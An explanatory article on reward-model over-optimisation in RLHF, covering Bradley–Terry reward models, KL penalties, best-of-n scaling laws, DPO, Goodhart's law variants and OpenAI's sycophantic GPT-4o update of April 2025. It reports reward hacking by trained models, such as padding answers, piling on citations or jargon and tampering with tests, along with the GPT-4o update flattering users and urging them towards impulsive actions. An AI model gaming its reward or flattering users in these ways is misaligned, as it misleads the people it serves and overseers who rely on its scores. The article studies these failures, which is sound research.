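# Reward-model over-optimisation and whether outcome accuracy is enough for alignment

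## Learned rewards and the two meanings of outcome accuracy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful and honest answers. People can still read two answers and say which one they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to learn a numerical score, then trains the language model to write text that scores well.

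The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the method famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of what developers now call post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a number matches the answer key or code passes its tests.

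In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can raise its score without getting better at the task. Checking results directly seems to remove that problem for tasks with checkable results, but it is harder than it looks to establish whether it does.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe on which most later work builds. It describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model intended to be aligned in the fairly modest sense of acting as its users intend. The researchers started from a pretrained language model, which only continues text and may answer a question with more questions. They trained it to imitate example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, and the result was the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy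 is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gave six pairwise comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. This was a language model with its last layer replaced by a new output, so that it took in a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returned a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*).

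The link between that number and people's choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. From this difference of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, the figure would be about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. If the labeller picked the response with 2.0, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the labeller picked the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the update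 moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero, but this is only a convention.

### Training the policy against the score

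With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise the score without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here *D* is the set of training prompts, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second term penalises drift from π_ref, and the developer sets the penalty's strength with β. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token (a word or a piece of one) "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

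The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the starting policy gives them equally often. A trained policy that gives A 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the starting policy, and one that always gives A has a divergence of 0.69 nats. The divergence is large when the trained policy often writes responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

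In the same toy case, suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. The best policy under the objective multiplies each response's old probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A's share rises from 50% to 73% when β is 1, to 88% when β is 0.5, and to more than 99.99% when β is 0.1. These shares are the same whether or not A is really the better response, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model equally whether the reward model is right or wrong.

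Policy-gradient training maximises reward by trial. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version popular for training on reasoning tasks, uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the expected reward. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, the two get an advantage of about 1.73 and the six about −0.58. When the reward covers the response as a whole, every token in it gets the same advantage, so a false step inside a successful response also becomes more likely.

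Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimise that leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward-model score. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the score. Selection also shifts the distribution of outputs, so researchers can use KL divergence to compare this method with reinforcement learning on one axis. The usual formula for the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It gives 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and about 5.9 for 1,000, so the distance grows slowly even as sampling takes far more compute. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound and in general not the exact value. For example, if a policy always writes the same response, selection returns that response for any *n*, and the true divergence is zero.

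### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states the assumption behind all of this, which is that there is a true reward, unknown to the developer, and that the preference data reflect it. The reward model supplies a proxy reward, which training raises in the hope that the true reward will rise with it. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experimenters substitute a measure they trust more than the proxy and call it the gold reward.

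Two approximations separate a reward model's score from what the developer wants. People's choices capture some of what makes an answer good, and the reward model captures some of what drove those choices. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". InstructGPT illustrates the first gap. The researchers asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the team really cared about. A reward model that reproduced every training label perfectly would therefore still have rewarded slightly different things from what the team wanted. The labels were also somewhat inconsistent, since the contractors who produced them agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

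Under Goodhart's law, a proxy like this tends to become less reliable when someone optimises hard for it. In a 1984 text on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know the law in a later, shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

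For example, suppose labellers often prefer longer answers because longer answers are often more complete. Length then predicts preference quite well in the comparison data, and a reward model fitted to that data will give some credit for length. A policy trained against that reward model can raise its score by padding its answers. Its answers then get longer for reasons unrelated to completeness, and length no longer predicts preference, at least for this policy's answers.

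Over-optimisation is the name for optimising a proxy reward past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh ones drawn from the same task. An over-optimised policy may do very well on fresh prompts, as long as the reward model does the marking. As Lambert puts it in the lecture, the trouble lies in the measurement and not in generalisation. (The reward model may of course have overfitted its own data, which is one way for the measurement to go bad.)

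The related term "reward hacking" refers to the behaviour of raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it. Padding answers is a mild case, and a coding model tampering with its tests is a more serious one. Reward hacking overlaps with over-optimisation but is not equivalent to it, since a policy can pad its answers a little while they are still improving overall.

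### A right verdict and a right answer

An obvious response to Goodhart's law is to make the reward more accurate, which is usually measured by outcome accuracy. That phrase can mean either the accuracy of the reward model's own judgements or a way of grading another model's work by its outcome.

Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. In practice, a human label takes the place of the true reward. The same idea applies to a judge, also called a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out reasons and then gives a verdict on one or more responses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reward for training a judge by reinforcement learning as 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not, whatever the judge's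 reasons. "Verdict accuracy" is a clearer name for this quantity.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict reached through wrong reasoning. A prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A names economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Response B puts most of the blame on Louis XVI's weakness as a leader. The human reviewer prefers A because B is historically inaccurate. The judge also picks A, but it writes that both responses are factually correct and that A is better structured. It still earns the full reward. The same reasoning would favour a well-structured false answer over a poorly structured true one, and nothing in the reward discourages it.

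For a solver, meaning a model that works on problems with checkable results, the outcome is the final answer. A verifier, which may be a simple program, compares the answer with the correct one or runs the tests, and the solver gets a final-answer reward only if the result is right. No labeller has to judge the particular response, and no learned proxy is needed if the answer key is sound.

The reasoning can go wrong here too. A solver asked to simplify 16/64 might strike out both 6s and report 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the right answer is 1/2. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the solution for 16/64 full marks.

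Neither kind of outcome reward assesses the reasoning, but they differ in how easily a model can earn them by luck. Wang and colleagues, who gave the French Revolution example, attribute this difference to the number of possible outcomes. An open mathematical answer is hard to guess, unlike a two-way verdict, so a correct one is fairly strong evidence of valid working. A model that reasons soundly half the time and otherwise picks at random would be right 75% of the time when judging pairs, and a third of its correct verdicts would be guesses. If it had to produce a number from a thousand equally likely candidates, only about one in a thousand of its correct answers would be a guess.

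The calculation makes final-answer rewards look somewhat better than they are, because bad reasoning is seldom random. A faulty rule, such as striking out the sixes, can repeatedly give the right answer on problems that happen to suit it. Some checkable tasks, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, also share the judge's weakness of having few possible outcomes, which makes it easier to be right by chance. Practitioners often drop these questions from training data or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. A comparison of two responses can't be rewritten this way, because choosing between the two is the whole task.

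Faulty reasoning also has different consequences for a solver and a judge. A solver's answer is the end product, so someone who needed only the simplified fraction loses nothing if the answer is correct. A judge's verdict may be used as the reward for another policy. That policy can then optimise whatever the verdicts actually depend on, such as tidy structure, on responses that no human labeller has compared.

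A third use of "outcome" can add to the confusion. An outcome reward model is a learned model that predicts whether a solution will end in a correct answer. It is usually trained by copying the label for the final result onto every token of the solution, so, as Lambert notes, the labels don't reflect errors in reasoning. This use of "outcome" belongs with the solver's kind, but the checker is again a learned proxy.

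Developers have two main ways to reward more than the outcome. Process supervision gives training feedback on the steps of the work as well as, or instead of, its result. A rubric is a list of weighted written criteria that a person or a model uses to grade a response. Both take more effort than comparing a verdict with a label or a number with an answer key, and both give the policy something else to optimise. That effort would be hard to justify if scoring outcomes correctly were enough for alignment. What can still go wrong under optimisation if the labels are right and the verifier never errs?

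## How quality rises and then falls as a learned reward is optimised

Most experiments on over-optimisation use imperfect labels and a reward model that reproduces them imperfectly, as most developers do. In these experiments, a policy's answers usually improve at first, then get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising.

### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human judges to look for this pattern. They used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers preferred the summaries of a moderately trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references.

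The team then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some stayed near the starting policy and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences, so higher scores went with worse summaries.

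ROUGE, a hand-written metric that is standard in summarisation research, did worse than the learned reward. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. When the researchers used best-of-n sampling to select for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected for a reward model's score. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only by imitation. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models' agreement was 62%. The better proxy therefore allowed more optimisation before quality declined, but did not prevent the decline.

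People had to judge every point on these curves, and the experiment that varied the KL penalty covered only one reward model. The experiment could show that quality peaked, but not what determines where the peak occurs.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model instead of people. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward.

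A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, with no noise added. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

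One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy with 12 million parameters scored the policy's answers. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was about the swirling winds of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold score for this one later recovered. Averaged over many prompts, the curves were smooth, and the gold score rose to a peak and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

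### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Different formulas fitted the two methods:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

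Here *R* is the average gold score, and α and β are fitted coefficients. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off.

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{bon}}}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

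The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, a value that the caption to one of the paper's plots mistakenly gives as the maximum score. It returns to zero at *d* = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. Beyond that point the selected answers are worse on average than the starting policy's.

For reinforcement learning, the same step gives

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

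With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at *d* = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling, this corresponds to about 147 samples per prompt.

| Samples (*n*) | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
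| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Drawing six samples gives almost three-quarters of the available gain. Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 22,000 takes 150 times as much computation and makes the answers worse.

The same coefficients would put the reinforcement-learning peak at *d* ≈ 20, or about 400 nats, so coefficients fitted to one method cannot be used for the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning peak is at *d* ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. The curve also falls more gently after its peak. At twice the peak's distance, the best-of-n formula predicts no remaining gain, while the reinforcement-learning formula predicts 61% of its maximum. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that formulas without this defect extrapolated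 less well.

True quality can peak under best-of-*n* because a larger *n* makes the chosen response more likely to come from the very top of the proxy-score ranking. With 10 samples, the chosen response is among the top 1% of possible responses to a prompt about 10% of the time. With 100 samples the figure is 63%, and with 1,000 it is practically 100%. Suppose that true quality rises with proxy score over most of the range but drops among the very highest-scoring responses. Average quality then improves as *n* first increases, but falls when *n* is so large that the chosen response nearly always comes from that top group. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which average true reward changes direction at most once, whether plotted against *n* or KL divergence. Quality can also fall first and recover later.

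A formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a test on new data matters more than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to only 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they could check only that a curve fitted to the early part of a run also fit the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

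### What moves the peak

A larger reward model gave a higher peak. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the formula would move the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did not follow this trend. Their accuracy at comparing pairs was close to chance, and the researchers left them out.

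More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger ones did not pass it much earlier. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. A reward model that guesses has a validation loss of 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and four passes over them lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less clean trend than they did with model size.

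Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not seem to exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

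It is tempting to treat KL divergence as a universal measure of how hard someone has optimised, and to look for a safe limit in nats. The experiments count against this. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, and also to reach the same degree of over-optimisation. In best-of-n the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, whereas in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can also change its wording in ways that affect neither reward, which adds to the divergence without optimising anything. Conversely, a small change aimed at the right place can alter its behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. (A KL penalty did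 not improve the gold score available at a given divergence in their runs, and acted much like stopping early.)

### The same shape without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It uses the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective in reverse, to read off the reward that would make any given policy the best one:

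$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The extra term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, and training adjusts the policy to make those choices more probable.

Methods without a reward model can also over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, with seven values of β to allow different amounts of drift. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and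 then fell as KL divergence increased. Many of the runs that allowed more drift did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. So these results are good evidence that quality peaks, but they only weakly favour one formula over the other.

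Model size had a clearer effect here than in Gao's experiments. The smallest models drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest declined less and showed little or no decline under IPO. This need not contradict Gao, who found that larger reward models do better. In a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so making the policy larger enlarges both.

### Measurements on newer models

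The rise and fall has held up better in later work than any particular formula for it, or the finding that policy size hardly matters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing with Qwen3 models. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. They trained smaller judges on its choices, then used each one to supply preferences for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories as it trains. They gave the policies Elo ratings based on pairwise comparisons by the gold evaluator.

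With a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, a policy of the same size reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Across the eight configurations with this type of judge, policies lost an average of 130 Elo between their peak and the end of training. Other runs were at or near their best when training stopped, but they might have declined with further training.

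In one set of these runs, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Gao found no such difference, but compared policies by KL divergence, and two policies can diverge from their starting points by different amounts in the same number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues found instead that smaller models declined sooner. The effect of policy size seems to depend on the method and on what one measures, and there is no good basis yet for predicting it in a new system.

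Later work also supports Gao's warning about KL divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports runs that used a bonus for varied output instead of the KL penalty. The divergence of Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at similar divergences.

The decline can also start very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning with GRPO went from 42 correct answers out of 84 at step 15 to 28 at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01, though it may not be on the same scale as Gao's figures. Eighty-four examples is a small sample, but accuracy also fell on a larger set of 320 held-out examples. The model got 141 of them right before training and wrong afterwards, and only 4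 changed from wrong to right. Over the same period, its answers became 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

The most careful recent extension concerns the amount of preference data, where Gao had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, began with a theoretical limit. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL divergence of *K* from its starting point and has learned from *M* comparisons, its average gain Δ cannot exceed

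$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with *K* applies even to a perfect reward model. It means that doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence, and it gives a theoretical reason for plotting quality against the square root of KL. The part with *M* comes from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. Once *K* passes the logarithm of the effective amount of data, further drift cannot raise the ceiling.

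The team then repeated Gao's best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, sampling up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As *M* went from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose almost exactly in line with √log *M*. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* 57.1%. Because the first two fits are so close, the finding is mainly that returns diminish steeply. A five-hundredfold increase in data raises √log *M* only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that flipped a third of the labels. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They did not train any policies, and left tests with human preferences to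 future work.

Optimising harder against a fixed reward model tends to lower quality eventually, but scaling up the reward model or its data raised the peak quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore makes a stronger claim than these curves support when it calls reward hacking "a structural instability of proxy-based alignment under scale".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

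The policies in the experiments by Gao, Rafailov and Raychev had at most 8 billion parameters, and none was deployed to the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case in a deployed system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

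OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal was often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this change and others in the same update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

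Before release, the new version's scores on OpenAI's standard tests were fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well. Those users' approval was a poor check on the new reward signal because it was close to what that signal measured.

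In this case a proxy reward clearly pulled the model away from what its developer wanted, but it is less clear that this was over-optimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI published no curve of quality against training and changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model first improved and then declined or whether the new mix of rewards was bad from the start. OpenAI described its own explanation as an early assessment.

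### What a gold model can miss

Most of the precise numbers above come from experiments in which a model stood in for people. Gao's gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture and the same kind of pretraining, so they may well share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error will look as if it is still improving. The real decline could then start earlier, or go deeper, than the gold curve suggests. Gao's proxies also learned from perfectly consistent labels, which human data does not provide. Aouad and colleagues made the gold and proxy models less alike by using a Llama model as gold and Qwen models as proxies, while every model in the main experiments of Raychev and colleagues came from the Qwen3 family.

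Errors in the gold model can also mislead in the other direction. The model was trained on people's judgements of fairly ordinary text, and heavily optimised answers are not ordinary, so a fall in its score may partly reflect its errors. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their gold evaluator's 79% agreement with Reddit votes on stories by people does not establish that it is reliable on stories by a policy in late training. In one of their highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When they had a different model compare stories from two kinds of training, it chose the kind with the higher gold rating in only 42 of 80 cases.

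Agreement with human labels roughly measures how closely a gold model matches people's preferences. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), built on Gao's design, matched 75.2% of held-out human preferences. Some of the remaining mismatch arises because people often disagree with one another, but some is probably model error. For example, Gao's proxy selected "a pothole" from 30,000 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the gold model scored it above the correct answer, a sponge.

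Even a gold model that matched every label would not capture the difference between what people choose and what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The GPT-4o update is an example of this difference. Real users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly could still have favoured overly agreeable answers.

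## Why optimisation separates the learned reward from the true one

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of the pattern Goodhart's law describes, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. These often occur together.

A regressional effect comes from random errors in the reward model, which scores some answers a little too high and others a little too low. The top-scoring answer out of a hundred is probably good, but its score is probably also too high, because choosing the highest score favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

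An extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the proxy worked. Padding is an example if, as Gao and colleagues suggest, a policy's answers grow longer than any in the comparison data, to lengths where more text no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It also warns that extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

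A causal effect occurs when the proxy and the true value are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the true value. For example, careful research tends to produce both accurate answers and plenty of citations. A policy that learns to add citations without doing the research raises its score without becoming more accurate, even if its answers look ordinary. Best-of-n sampling should be less prone to this because it only picks among answers the starting policy already writes, and among those, a well-cited answer may be more accurate.

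An adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant count the "cobra effect" as one, named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A coding model that tampers with its tests does something similar. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and cautioned that the trends they measured might break down in models capable of them. They attributed the fall in their gold scores mainly to extremal effects, partly because simple noise can't produce such a fall.

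### Noise reduces the gain without reversing it

Let *V* be the true value of a response, *Z* the reward model's error and *U* = *V* + *Z* the proxy score. Assume that *V* and *Z* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. To find how much of a high score is real, split the true value into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

$$V = kU + (V - kU)$$

Now choose *k* so that the remainder is uncorrelated with *U*. Since *V* and *Z* are independent, the covariance of *V* with *U* is just Var(*V*), so the right choice is *k* = Var(*V*)/Var(*U*). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation also means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. This gives

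$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; u$$

Half of any gain in the score is real if quality and error have equal variances, and a quarter is real if the error has three times the variance of quality. When both variances are 1, the selected response has an average score of 2.2 for 10 samples, 3.5 for 100 and 4.6 for 1,000, while its average true value is 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3. The score overstates quality by more as the number of samples grows, but the responses keep getting better.

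The fraction in the formula is positive whenever quality varies, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds when the noise has a different shape but stays within narrow limits. Their gold scores did fall, so either the noise violated these assumptions or some other effect lowered the scores.

Dropping independence alone doesn't produce a peak either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on quality. For jointly normal variables, the fraction becomes

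$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,Z)}$$

The covariance is negative if the reward model tends to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones. A strongly negative covariance can make *k* negative when errors vary more than quality, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude by assumption. Quality would then fall from the start of optimisation. The relationship is always a straight line, so quality cannot rise first and fall later.

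Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that as the score threshold rises, the correlation between score and quality among the responses above it shrinks towards zero, even while their average quality keeps climbing. They call this case benign. So if a reward model can no longer rank its highest-scoring responses by quality, that alone doesn't show that average quality is falling.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

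Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether a KL penalty keeps the policy safe when extreme errors are less rare. Their answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

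Take an output that the starting policy writes once in a million responses, and suppose that training raises this to once in a hundred while leaving the relative frequencies of all other outputs alone. With *q* as the old probability and α as the new one, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

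Suppose a policy is trained to produce one particular output 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly gives that output a score of 10,000. The mean proxy reward rises by about 100, although at most 1% of the outputs have changed. A developer who watched only the divergence and the reward would see a large improvement from a policy that had barely changed.

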